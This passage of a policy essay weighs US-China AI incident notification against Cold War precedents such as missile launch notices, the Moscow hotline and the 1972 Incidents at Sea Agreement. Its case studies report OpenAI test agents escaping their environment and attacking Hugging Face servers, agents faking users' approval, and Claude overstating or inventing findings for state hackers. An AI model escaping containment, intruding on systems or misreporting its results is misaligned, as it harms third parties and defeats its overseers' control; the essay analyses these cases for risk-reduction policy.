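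The Chinese reaction seems to have been worry rather than panic. Elmgren and Koh write that Mythos became "a topic of significant concern" for their Chinese counterparts working on AI risks, though senior leaders may have seen it differently. In the same months, Chinese institutions grew warier of Anthropic's products. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) reports that China's national vulnerability database listed an alleged backdoor in Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. She does not connect these events with Mythos.

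Advance notice would probably have changed little. Anthropic's announcement already gave Beijing most of what a government message would have contained, and a week's warning would not have helped Chinese defenders much without access to the model or a list of the flaws. They were worried that an American company had this capability, which advance notice would not have changed.

The surprise may even have helped the two governments start talking. Elmgren and Koh count the release among the signs that both were beginning to see similar dangers. This counts against the assumption that every surprise makes relations worse, though it isn't an argument for surprising a rival on purpose.

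A Chinese release later that summer had a less constructive effect. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3, a freely downloadable model that came close to the best American ones. Xiao describes shock in Silicon Valley, followed by an argument in Washington over whether Chinese companies had distilled American models, that is, trained their own models on the American models' answers. Bessent then raised the possibility of sanctions. Advance notice from Beijing would have removed the surprise but not the dispute over distillation, which was about how the Chinese companies had acquired their abilities.

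### The OpenAI agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face's servers without being told to. Hugging Face is an American company that hosts AI models and data for developers worldwide. OpenAI disclosed that month that internal models had hacked third-party sites, and Xiao cites the case as a reason for governments to keep talking.

Huxiu gives the most detailed figures. It reports that about 1,200 agents were active between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board they had set up themselves. About 700 of them got out of their closed test environment and onto the internet, and some obtained private data from Hugging Face. OpenAI later published a 37-page report. Huxiu gives no source for the individual numbers, while Xiao describes a single agent, so the numbers are less certain than the break-in itself.

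If Washington had reported one escaped agent on the first day and Chinese engineers had then seen traffic from hundreds, Beijing might have concluded that Washington had lied. An early notice therefore needs to separate what the company has confirmed from what it is still counting.

Elmgren and Koh designed their channel for events like this, in which an AI system acts outside its developer's control and affects somebody else's computers. Washington could still reasonably have decided that the incident was too small to create a duty to tell anyone. Private data leaked, but there are no reports that the agents endangered lives or damaged infrastructure, and the companies appear to have contained them without a large-scale emergency response. The threshold for the real channel may be just as high, since Huxiu cites American media reports that it is meant for events that could seriously threaten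 national security.

The number of minor incidents is a good reason for a high bar. Huxiu also cites a count by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, of 1,664 cases of AI systems acting out of control between February and 9 August, including 306 in July, or about ten a day that month. Most did no real damage, and many involved things like an agent faking a user's approval. If every case led to a message between governments, the officials on duty would soon stop reading them carefully.

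But someone has to decide which cases are serious enough, and Huxiu points out that the published terms do not specify whether the governments decide this separately or jointly. If the sender decides alone, the other side can't tell whether silence means that nothing has happened or that the sender thought it too minor to mention. The governments could report minor cases in a monthly summary and keep the urgent line for the rest. This would also give the staff some practice.

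A notice during the attack could have been short:

> A US company's AI agents entered outside servers without permission during testing. No US government body ordered or directed this. The company is shutting the agents down and does not yet know how many are active. We have no sign so far that they have reached networks in China. We will send their network addresses within two hours. Please tell us if you see them.

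A message to Beijing would not have changed what happened to Hugging Face, because the two companies had to stop the agents themselves. According to Xiao, they had help from an open-source Chinese model made by Z.ai, and she takes this as evidence that international cooperation matters when AI fails unexpectedly. It is at least as good an argument for open models. Anyone can download and run such a model, so the people fighting the intrusion presumably didn't need to contact anyone in China.

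The notice would have been far more valuable if the agents had broken into a Chinese state laboratory. Its engineers would have seen a large, coordinated intrusion from the computers of a leading American AI company, with private data going missing. Xiao warns that governments in such a position may have little time or information to tell a technical failure from an attack. The message above would have given Beijing an early, innocent explanation and something to check it against. OpenAI's later report would also have helped, because a government that invents an accident as cover would have trouble producing 37 pages of consistent technical detail about it.

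This assumes that Washington knew in time. If the agents were active for only about six days, a company that took a week to understand the attack would have told its government after it was over. A rule between governments therefore needs a domestic rule requiring companies to report serious cases to their own government before they finish investigating. Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that reporting systems are underdeveloped in both countries, but they would start on the channel anyway because those systems could take too long to mature.

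### Espionage with Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on Claude and spent about ten days investigating it. It published its findings on 13 November as *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The company said with high confidence that the users were a Chinese state-sponsored group. They targeted about thirty organisations worldwide, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. By Anthropic's estimate, the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while humans made a few important decisions.

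Anthropic closed the accounts, warned the affected organisations and contacted the authorities during its investigation, so US officials probably knew well before the public. If the attribution is right, part of the Chinese state knew before Anthropic did, although China's diplomats may not have. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson said the day after publication that he was not familiar with the details and that China opposes hacking. Some security researchers outside China were dissatisfied because Anthropic had published no technical indicators that would let others check its conclusion.

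Elmgren and Koh would keep this case out of their channel because Anthropic attributed it to a state. But an event can move out of scope during an investigation. On the first day, Anthropic had evidence only that somebody was misusing its model, which is one of the shared risks the channel is supposed to cover. About ten days later it had a suspect, and the case was no longer in scope. A strict deadline would have required Washington to alert Beijing when it knew least about who was responsible.

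If the hackers worked for the Chinese government, a notice to Beijing might have reached them while Anthropic was still watching, and they could have destroyed evidence or switched to another tool. This risk was much smaller after Anthropic had closed the accounts, because the hackers already knew that someone had caught them. Washington could then have told Beijing that a group apparently based in China had used an American model against organisations in several countries. It could also have supplied enough technical detail to trace the group and asked Beijing to investigate.

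That request makes sense if Beijing did not order the operation, for instance because the hackers were criminals or a contractor acting on its own. If Beijing did order it, it would reply with a denial much like its public one. Either way, the notice would not have prevented the break-ins. At most, it might have let Beijing quietly stop a contractor without having to respond to a public accusation.

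China can face the same problem in reverse. If the officials who run its vulnerability database really had found a backdoor in Claude, Anthropic or the US government would have been the natural one to tell. But Chinese officials might suspect that one of them had put it there. Xiao lists "AI vulnerability notification" among the things the two governments should work on. Notification would be easy for an ordinary programming error and much harder for anything that looks deliberate.

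According to Anthropic's report, Claude also often overstated what it had found for the hackers and sometimes made things up, including passwords that didn't work. An intelligence service that relied on such material could alarm its own government about a threat that did not exist. A Chinese agency could make the same mistake as the American analyst in the case of the Chinese ship, and Washington would have as little warning of it as Beijing had in the spring.

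### Scope and danger compared

The last column of this table is a judgement about how each event could have led to a clash. Four cases are too few to show how often such events happen.

| Event | Inside Elmgren and Koh's scope? | Covered by Schmidt's advance notice? | Could it plausibly have escalated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese ship, spring 2026 | Probably not: nobody knew that AI was at fault until the danger had passed | No | Yes, within hours, through an armed boarding |
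| Mythos, April 2026 | No: nothing went wrong | Yes, though the ability emerged only in testing | Only slowly, through fear of falling behind |
| OpenAI agents, July 2026 | Yes in kind, but probably too small | No | Unlikely as it happened; plausible if they had hit Chinese state networks |
| Espionage with Claude, September 2025 | No, once Anthropic had attributed it to a state | No | Possibly, if a victim had mistaken spying for preparation for sabotage |

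The event that best fits the proposed scope was not very dangerous as it happened, and the most dangerous one falls outside it. This is partly because Elmgren and Koh sensibly chose cases that rivals could discuss without accusing each other. But the channel would therefore work best when a government knows that its own side has had an accident, whereas the ship incident was dangerous because American officials were confident and wrong about China. A channel meant to catch that kind of mistake would have to let either government ask urgent questions about the other's conduct, even when nobody yet suspects that AI is involved.

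## Missile launch notices between nuclear powers

Schmidt models an AI rule on the warnings that nuclear powers give each other before testing long-range missiles. Washington and Moscow still exchange these warnings, although no treaty now limits how many strategic weapons they deploy. But the practice is newer and more limited than Schmidt described, and China and the United States have never agreed to it. It also depends on features of missile launches that AI training runs mostly lack.

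### What the agreements require

At Aspen, Schmidt said the "no surprise" rule dates from the 1950s and 60s. He added that everyone who hears of a launch watches it to train their own missile defence systems, according to AI Business' *Eric Schmidt calls for superpowers to adopt a Cold War approach*.

No agreement from those decades required the United States or the Soviet Union to announce a missile test. The Soviet Union chose to publicly warn ships away from part of the Pacific before tests in 1960. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the two governments set up a hotline and banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, but neither step required them to give notice of a launch.

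The first duty to give notice of missile launches dates from 30 September 1971. The U.S. Department of State's text of the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* requires each side to announce a planned launch only if the missile will fly beyond that side's territory in the direction of the other. The agreement sets no deadline and does not say what the notice should contain. The Soviet Union did not have to announce a missile fired from western Russia to Kamchatka, on the Pacific coast, because it came down on Soviet soil.

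The same agreement covers accidents. Each side must immediately report an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and could lead to war. It must also report unidentified objects on its missile warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if they could create a risk of war. It must report these even if it did not cause them. Either government may ask the other for information.

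These rules did not cover most test launches. SALT II, a 1979 arms treaty that the United States never ratified, would have extended them to some launches from land but none from submarines. In 1982, President Ronald Reagan proposed notice of every long-range launch. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), a history of launch notices, says that Moscow at first refused to consider such measures apart from a wider arms treaty. By May 1988, both sides had drafted similar procedures for that treaty. Once they decided to treat launch notices separately, they signed an agreement in about two weeks.

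The 1988 *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*, published by the U.S. Department of State, requires at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, whatever its direction. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile's re-entry vehicles, the parts that carry warheads, will come down. It stays valid for four days, so a short delay for bad weather doesn't require a new notice.

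The sender can leave a lot out of a notice. Submarines depend on hiding, so for a launch at sea the sender gives the location only as a quarter of the ocean, or a particular sea or bay. The sender also decides how large an impact area to declare and doesn't have to explain the purpose of the test. The START I treaty of 1991 required notices to include the type of missile and details of the radio signals that carry its flight data, but those provisions lapsed in December 2009.

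Schmidt therefore dated the rule too early, by a few years for the limited duty and by about two decades for the full one. He also exaggerated in saying that countries "notify everyone", since the 1988 notices go to one government. The closest thing to a general rule is the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary 2002 arrangement for sharing notices of missile and space launches. It has 145 members but no fixed deadline for notices, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), and China has not joined.

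The actual dates are less encouraging for an AI rule than the ones Schmidt gave. Intercontinental missiles had been in service for almost three decades before the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to announce every launch, and they agreed only when relations were improving under Mikhail Gorbachev.

### How a notice travels and how the receiver checks it

The notices go through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, which the two governments agreed in September 1987 to set up. The U.S. State Department runs the American centre. The department's *NRRC Watch Center* describes three eight-hour shifts a day, with technical specialists at the terminals and written procedures for handling messages. A Russian speaker must always be on duty. By 2012 the centre was exchanging information with more than 55 governments, according to the department's *United States Nuclear Risk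 Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012).

Washington and Moscow wanted the centres for different reasons. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, write that Americans feared an unintended nuclear war started by a misreading or a third party, while Soviet leaders were more afraid of direct conflict with an increasingly powerful United States. A notice was useful against both dangers, so the two sides did not have to agree on which was greater. The AI channel may also benefit from not requiring such agreement, since Washington and Beijing have different worries too.

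Launch notices are only a small share of the notifications the United States and Russia have exchanged. Under New START, a 2010 treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons, they also told each other about movements of missile launchers and similar activities. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* counted 19,852 of these notifications from February 2011 to 2020, or roughly 2,000 a year. TIME reported that Russia alone sent more than 1,000 messages a year until March 2023, when it stopped sending New START data and sent only occasional launch notices. The routine messages presumably kept the staff in practice.

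The country that receives a launch notice can check it within minutes of the launch. Satellites detect the heat of the rocket's exhaust, and radars then track the missile to predict where it will land. Officers check whether the missile left the declared area on the declared day and is heading for the declared patch of ocean. If the launch matches the notice, they have no reason to react, but if the missile heads elsewhere, or if twenty missiles are launched instead of one, they can disregard the notice and treat the launch as a possible attack.

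The same satellites and radars would expose a government that sent no notice, so it would gain little by trying to hide a long-range test from a rival with good sensors. The notice mostly gives the rival information it would have had a day later anyway, but it also means the rival already has an innocent explanation when it detects the launch.

Countries can give notice of attacks as well as tests. Alberque and colleagues record that Russia notified the United States in 2024 before firing its new Oreshnik missile at targets in Ukraine. The strike still escalated the war, and the notice did not protect the people in the target area. But it gave American officers a reason not to mistake the missile for the start of an attack on the United States, a mistake that would have been far more dangerous.

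### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia and other governments of the launch weeks earlier, but the message did not reach the crews of Russia's early-warning radars. The crews saw a large rocket climbing steeply off the Norwegian coast, and Russian officers mistook it for a missile from an American submarine.

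A nuclear war would be unlikely to start with a single missile, unless the missile was meant to explode high above Russia and blind the radars before a larger strike. The alarm went up the chain of command. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had, for the first time, used the nuclear briefcase that connects the president with his commanders. Within minutes, the radars showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia, and it came down in the Arctic near Spitsbergen.

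The 1988 agreement did not apply, because the launch was Norwegian and the rocket wasn't a weapon. So Norway's notice went through ordinary diplomatic channels rather than to the Risk Reduction Center in Moscow, where staff were on duty to receive launch notices. The 1971 duty to report unidentified objects arguably did apply, but no message from Moscow to Washington appears in the usual accounts. Officers who think an attack may have begun have reason not to consult the suspected attacker.

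Specialists disagree about how dangerous the episode was. Peter Pry, a former CIA analyst, ranked it among the most dangerous moments of the nuclear age because the alarm reached a president who would have had only minutes to decide. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian arms negotiator, took a much calmer view in 1997. On that view, the warning system worked properly by flagging an unknown object, alerting the leadership in case a decision was needed and dropping the alarm once the radars showed no threat. No second missile appeared, and Russia was not in a crisis with the United States. Yeltsin was also fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and had some reason to dramatise the story.

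The calmer view of that morning is more convincing. But the good relations of 1995 had nothing to do with the notice system, and the same mistake during a crisis could have gone much worse.

Norway gave Russia advance notice of its 1995 rocket launch, as a "no surprises" rule would require, but the Russian government did not pass the notice on to the people who needed it. An AI notice could easily fail in the same way. Within an hour or two, it might have to pass from a duty officer at a foreign ministry to a cyber agency, and then to the engineers watching a power company's network. Any test of the AI channel should therefore include those engineers, since a drill that ended at the foreign ministry would not have revealed the problem in 1995.

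### The joint centre that never opened

The false alarm strengthened the case for sharing early-warning data as well as launch notices. In September 1998, Yeltsin and President Bill Clinton agreed to exchange this data, and in June 2000 the two governments signed a memorandum for a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. Sixteen Americans and nineteen Russians would staff it day and night. They would first share data on their own countries' long-range launches, then add shorter-range missiles and launches by other countries. In a case like the Norwegian rocket, the Americans at the center could have told the Russians what US sensors had detected.

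A second memorandum, in December 2000, would have required notice before and after a much wider range of launches, including space launches. Both plans then stalled, according to Alberque and colleagues. George W. Bush became president in 2001 and prioritised missile defence, and the two governments could not agree on who would pay for the centre, how Russia would tax it or who would be liable for accidents. Russia also refused to carry out the wider notice scheme while the United States pursued missile defences with NATO in Europe. Talks resumed under Barack Obama, but the two sides abandoned them after Russia violated a treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

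Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined notice agreements last, while broad and intrusive systems often fail. The contrast between 1988 and 2000 fits this, though timing may also explain part of it, since the first agreement came during a thaw and the second shortly before relations soured. The joint centre also had more ways to fail, because it required a building, a budget and years of agreement about its purpose, while a message requires only a sender and a receiver. The US-China AI channel could run into similar trouble if the governments try to add shared monitoring or joint model testing before they have a working way to send a notice.

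### China's agreement with Russia and its notices to Washington

China has accepted a binding duty to give notice of launches, but only to Russia. The two countries signed the agreement in Beijing on 13 October 2009. Russia had pressed for it because most Chinese tests of intercontinental missiles fly north or north-east, towards Russian territory.

The agreement covers ballistic missiles with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres when either side fires them in the other's general direction. The launching side gives notice 24 hours to 30 days in advance and confirms the launch within 48 hours. Special terms apply to missiles launched within minutes of each other, which could look like an attack. Each side could skip the advance notice for one launch in the first five years and can now skip it for two launches a year. This makes the agreement less burdensome, but it also makes a missing notice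 weaker evidence of hostility, because the launching side may only be using its allowance. In 2020, the two governments extended the agreement until December 2030.

China has avoided a similar agreement with the United States. Alberque and colleagues suggest it may fear that American intelligence would use the notices to learn when and where to watch. China also tests many missiles, more in 2021 than the rest of the world combined, and may not want to draw attention to them. It rarely fires missiles eastward, so it has had less need to reassure the Americans than to reassure the Russians.

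China made an exception on 25 September 2024, when it fired an intercontinental missile more than 11,000 kilometres into the Pacific, its first such test there since 1980. China said it had notified "relevant countries" beforehand, and press reports named the United States, Australia, France, Japan and New Zealand. French Polynesia complained that nobody had told it. Alberque and colleagues think China was probably more open than usual because the launch was so unusual and its neighbours were likely to object. Still, they saw the notice as a hopeful sign and recommended building on it.

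The next test, on 6 July 2026, was less encouraging. A Chinese nuclear-powered submarine fired a ballistic missile into the Pacific, and a State Department official said that China had given the United States only a few hours' notice and too little detail, according to AsiaOne's *US criticises China for short notice ahead of missile test* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry replied that the United States launches missiles from submarines every year, and accused it of applying double standards.

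The dispute then moved to Geneva, where governments negotiate on disarmament. In their *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) of 11 August, the United States and 40 other governments called for at least 24 hours' notice of every long-range missile and space launch, including the general class of missile or rocket, the launch window, the launch area and the planned direction. China Military's *China rejects US 'political manipulation' over missile test notification* (2026) reports that the American delegate complained that China had given at most two hours' notice. China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, rejected the criticism the same day, saying that China had sent the notice as a gesture of goodwill and that the Hague Code does not bind China because it never joined.

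Li also said that China had tested intercontinental missiles only three times. That can hardly be right unless he was counting only flights into the open ocean, because many Chinese missiles have flown towards Russia.

Two hours is longer than the missile's flight, so the notice could have prevented a false alarm if American officials passed it on quickly. But it left little margin for the kind of delay that made Norway's notice fail. The response also shows a weakness of voluntary notices. China did not owe the notice, yet 41 governments responded by asking for more. Officials in Beijing who had opposed sending it could now argue that openness only invites complaints. If the two countries had agreed on a deadline beforehand, they would at least have known whether China had met it. The AI incident channel has no published deadline either, so its first notice could start the same dispute.

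### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia with no legally binding limits on their deployed strategic weapons (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The 1988 agreement did not expire with it because it has no end date, and either side must give twelve months' written notice to leave.

When the United States announced in 2023 that it would stop supplying New START data, a Russian deputy foreign minister said that Moscow would still send launch notices under the 1988 agreement, China Daily reported. In August 2026, the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium said that both countries were still fulfilling that agreement. Outsiders can't confirm this directly because the messages are confidential. The best evidence is that neither government has accused the other of failing to send a notice, though they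 have accused each other of much else.

The United States has also proposed launch notices among all five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including China. That proposal had "not yet gained consensus" by May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction*. India and Pakistan have a launch agreement. Schmidt offers missile notices as a model for the United States and China, but as of August 2026 the two countries had no such agreement. China gave only occasional notices, along with public warnings to ships and aircraft.

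### How a training run differs from a launch

| | Missile launch | Training run |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Usually under an hour, on a planned date | Weeks or months, with restarts and later additions |
| Visibility | Satellites and radars detect it within minutes | It happens inside a data centre |
| Who does it | Mostly armed forces | Mostly companies |
| What notice gives away | When and where to watch | The timing and scale of a valuable project |
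| What remains afterwards | Test data and a used missile | A model that others may fear |

The difference in duration is probably the easiest to handle. Developers plan their largest runs well in advance because they have to reserve the chips, so they could announce a start date and an approximate size. The four-day window from 1988 would be useless, but a government could update its notice if a run grew or the developer later extended the training. Deciding which additions require an updated notice would be harder, since a fairly small amount of extra training can give an existing model new abilities.

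A much bigger problem is that AI training runs are harder to see than missile launches. A launch notice prevents a false alarm because the other side will detect the launch and could mistake it for an attack. If nobody outside a company knows about a training run, nobody will misread it, and a notice could itself cause alarm. The other country also can't watch the run to check that the notice was accurate, although chip purchases, power use and leaks may give some clues. If a company ran one without giving notice, the other country couldn't count on finding out.

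Notices could be more useful when a training run is partly visible. Suppose Chinese intelligence learns that an American company has filled a new data centre with chips and put its staff under unusual secrecy. Beijing might suspect a military project, and a notice that the company was training a commercial model would offer another explanation. But radar can confirm within minutes that a missile is heading for empty ocean, and there is no equally quick way to check what a company intends to do with a model.

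The US government could give notice of AI training runs even though private companies control them. It can already report private space launches, which the Hague Code covers, because companies need a licence to launch and have to tell officials their plans. It has no comparable licence for starting a training run, so, as with incidents, it would first need a domestic reporting rule. Companies would probably resist one, since the information would be valuable to competitors.

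Beijing fears that launch notices help American intelligence, and both governments would have the same fear about AI notices. Knowing the location and dates of a training run would help a hostile intelligence service choose which staff to recruit and which computers to attack. The 1988 agreement reduced this kind of risk for submarine launches by letting the launching government name only a quarter of an ocean. An AI notice could similarly give a size range and a month but not the site. Rivals would then learn little beyond what they already assume, which is that the leading companies are training large models.

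The last row of the table shows the most serious difference. Once a test missile has landed where its owner said it would, the danger that a rival will mistake it for an attack is over. But a successful training run may leave the rival more worried, because it produces the model the rival feared. Advance notice might correct a false belief about what a company was building, but it could not reassure the rival the way a missile's harmless landing does.

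An AI incident has more in common with a launch. It can begin suddenly, the victim may see it on its own networks, and a wrong guess about its cause could lead to retaliation within hours. The accident clauses of 1971 are therefore a better precedent for an incident channel than the launch notices that Schmidt cites. The clauses require a government to report an accident at once, and to report alarming signals on its own systems even when it doesn't know who caused them. Under a similar AI rule, a Chinese agency that found an intruder in a power grid would tell Washington what it saw, and American officials could then ask their companies whether any had lost control of a model.

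## The Moscow hotline and the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

Launch notices cover events that one side has planned, but during the Cold War, Washington and Moscow also needed ways to handle events that neither had planned, such as a war between their allies or a collision between their ships. In 1963 they set up a hotline, a direct link for their leaders to use in a crisis. In 1972 they agreed on rules for warships and aircraft that met at sea, and their navies began meeting every year to discuss violations. The hotline helped in 1967, although the Soviet leadership also used it to make a threat. The naval agreement probably did more to prevent accidents, but the figures its supporters quote are weak evidence.

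### From the Cuban missile crisis to the hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, official messages between Washington and Moscow took about six hours to arrive. A long letter that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent on 26 October took almost twelve, and a second letter with harsher terms arrived before President John F. Kennedy had answered the first. When Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to remove his missiles from Cuba, Moscow radio broadcast his reply to save time.

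The idea of a direct link predated the Cuban missile crisis. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) traces it to 1958, when the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling and a magazine editor, Jess Gorkin, suggested it to American officials. Negotiations began in 1962 but stalled until the crisis showed why fast communication mattered. When the two governments signed the agreement on 20 June 1963, Kennedy (1963) called it a first step towards reducing the risk of war "by accident or miscalculation".

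The hotline was a teletype, which prints typed messages, because the negotiators feared that leaders on a telephone might lose their tempers, phrase things badly or be poorly translated. Operators have tested the system every hour since 1963, according to Maranzani. The tests kept the machines and their operators ready but gave the leaders no practice.

### What the messages changed in 1967

The leaders first used the hotline in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when Israel attacked Egypt, starting the Six-Day War. Premier Alexei Kosygin's message left Moscow at 7:47 am Washington time and arrived 12 minutes later, according to The Liberty Incident, a website about an attack on an American ship that week. The American terminal was in the Pentagon, so the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had the line extended to the White House. President Lyndon Johnson replied within about an hour. By 10 June the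 two men had exchanged 20 messages, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

Simon and Simon compared these messages with other records of the war. They found that Kosygin's first message was vague and could have waited a few hours. They suspect that the Soviet leadership drafted it before the fighting began, perhaps to gain time for its Arab allies.

The exchange on 6 June was more useful. Egypt had accused American aircraft of joining the Israeli attack, and Soviet media were repeating the charge. American diplomats had already complained, without much effect. Johnson then told Kosygin on the hotline that "you know where our carriers are". Moscow asked its ships watching the American fleet in the Mediterranean whether American planes had taken part. They had not, and the accusation disappeared from the Soviet media.

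In this case a message led a government to check a dangerous claim with its own sensors, much as a launch notice does. But Kosygin never told Johnson what the ships had reported, so the Americans kept trying to refute a charge that Moscow had already dropped. Johnson complained on 7 June that seven Arab countries had broken off relations because of the charge.

On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, off the Egyptian coast. Johnson told Kosygin that American aircraft were going to the scene only to investigate. Without that message, Soviet crews might have seen carrier planes flying towards Egypt and concluded that the accusation was true. Kosygin passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson he had. Simon and Simon write that the American openness impressed the Soviet leadership.

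However, Johnson's message to Moscow was incomplete and described the flight in the mildest terms. An earlier fleet order, reprinted in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, had directed two carriers to launch eight armed attack planes, with fighter cover, "to defend USS Liberty". The message still reassured Kosygin, probably because the planes did nothing to contradict it.

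Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to warn that Moscow would take all necessary actions, "including military", unless Washington made Israel stop its advance into Syria, a Soviet ally. The Americans replied that Israel had accepted a ceasefire, was about to stop fighting and did not intend to take Damascus, and they made no threat of their own. Johnson also asked for help reaching the Syrian government, since the United States no longer had an embassy there, and Kosygin confirmed that he had contacted it. The leaders exchanged six messages in a little over three hours, and the fighting ended that day.

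It is hard to say how much of this the hotline achieved. Washington also turned its Mediterranean fleet towards Syria, so Moscow had more than Johnson's words to consider. Simon and Simon give most of the credit to the level-headed American response. The hotline delivered both the threat and the reply quickly, and a less patient president could have used the same three hours to make things much worse.

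The rest of the diplomatic system could not keep up with the hotline. On 6 June, Johnson's reply reached Moscow after the two countries' ambassadors to the United Nations had started negotiating in New York, and the Soviet ambassador learned its contents from his American counterpart. On 10 June, a Soviet intelligence officer arranged lunch with an American official to find out how Washington would react if Soviet forces intervened, but the answer no longer mattered by the time they met. An AI incident channel that relied on slow reports from companies would have the same problem.

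Nobody used the hotline in the three weeks before the war, when it might have done the most good. On 12 May, Moscow gave Egypt a false report that Israeli troops were massing on the Syrian border. Egypt then moved its army into Sinai, expelled the UN troops there and closed the straits leading to Israel's southern port. A quick exchange about where the Israeli troops were could have helped, but the 1963 agreement did not require either government to start one.

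### The 1973 war

Simon and Simon write that the 1967 messages are the only hotline correspondence scholars can readily consult, so the hotline's effect in the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 is harder to judge. Leonid Brezhnev and President Richard Nixon exchanged hotline messages about ceasefire violations on 23 October, but the fighting continued.

The Soviet ambassador delivered the most dangerous message of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war by telephone, not over the hotline. On the evening of 24 October, he read Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, a letter in which Brezhnev threatened to send troops to Egypt alone if the Americans would not join him. Washington raised the alert level of its forces worldwide without telling Moscow. Officials expected Moscow to notice and meant the surprise as a signal, which a rule against surprises would have hindered. The Soviet Union did not send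 troops, but the alert may not have been the reason, since Washington was also pressing Israel to stop fighting and Egypt dropped its request for Soviet and American forces.

### The cyber line and the 2016 election

In June 2013, the United States and Russia agreed to exchange messages about cyber incidents through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which already handled launch notices. They also agreed to connect the government teams that respond to cyberattacks. If an attack appeared to come from the other country, officials could ask about it before retaliating, which is close to the purpose of the planned AI channel.

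The Obama administration first used the cyber line on 31 October 2016, according to The Independent. By then, US intelligence agencies had publicly accused Russia of stealing and leaking emails to influence the presidential election. The White House later confirmed that it had contacted Moscow about malicious activity aimed at state election systems, in a statement the Election Law Blog reproduces from the New York Times. NBC Philadelphia reported that the administration warned in the message that international law, including the law for armed conflict, applied in cyberspace and that Washington would hold Russia to it.

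Moscow acknowledged the message and denied the accusation after the election. The leaks continued until just before the vote. American officials found no sign that anyone had changed the vote count, but this is weak evidence that the warning worked, because Russia may never have intended to change it. In late December, Washington expelled 35 Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions.

The cyber line delivered the message as intended, but Washington was using it to warn Moscow about something it believed Moscow was doing on purpose. Russia had no innocent explanation, and confessing would have done it serious harm. Given this case, Elmgren and Koh's wish to keep attribution out of the AI channel makes sense. If the first message on a new line is an accusation, officials at the other end may treat later messages as accusations too.

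The warning also became public within weeks, when a senior intelligence official told NBC that it had been muddled. *One Day After Senior Intelligence Official Leaks Details of “Red Phone” Call* (2016), a post on the blog emptywheel, describes the leak with alarm and points out that Russia cut back communications with the United States a day later. The leak was probably not the main cause, since relations were already very bad, but officials who expect their messages to appear in the press will write less candidly.

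### The 1972 rules for ships and aircraft

In the 1960s, Soviet warships began following American carriers around the world, and the two sides harassed each other. In May 1967, the destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan while trying to keep them away from a carrier. A year later, a Soviet bomber made several low passes near the carrier USS Essex and then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing everyone on the plane (Pedrozo 2012, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*). Moscow could easily have suspected that the Americans had shot the bomber down.

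The United States proposed talks on preventing incidents at sea in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. McKinney (2019), reviewing the book *Incidents at Sea*, writes that Soviet officials apparently feared that a young, inexperienced officer might start a confrontation between the superpowers. Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* describes how naval staffs did most of the negotiating in two nine-day sessions, away from political attention. US Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

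*Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016) sets out the 1972 agreement's main provisions. Ships must stay well clear of each other and must not disrupt the other side's formations or hinder ships that are launching aircraft. They may follow and watch the other side's ships only from a safe distance. They may not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at those ships or shine lights at their bridges. Pilots may not practise attacks on the other side's ships or perform aerobatics over them.

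The agreement also requires ships to use recognised signals to show what they are about to do, such as launch aircraft. Each side usually gives mariners and pilots three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger them. When ships collide or suffer damage in an encounter, the navies exchange information through their naval attachés in each other's capitals.

The ban on mock attacks shows how such rules can prevent a war. Before 1972, a captain who saw guns turning towards his ship had perhaps seconds to decide whether this was the usual harassment or a real attack. If both navies obey the ban, captains rarely have to make that decision. But a mock attack that breaks the ban is more alarming than one was when such behaviour was normal.

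The rules had gaps. The two sides never agreed on a minimum distance, so each captain had to judge what "well clear" meant. The agreement also left out submerged submarines, at American insistence. American and Russian submarines were still colliding in 1992 and 1993.

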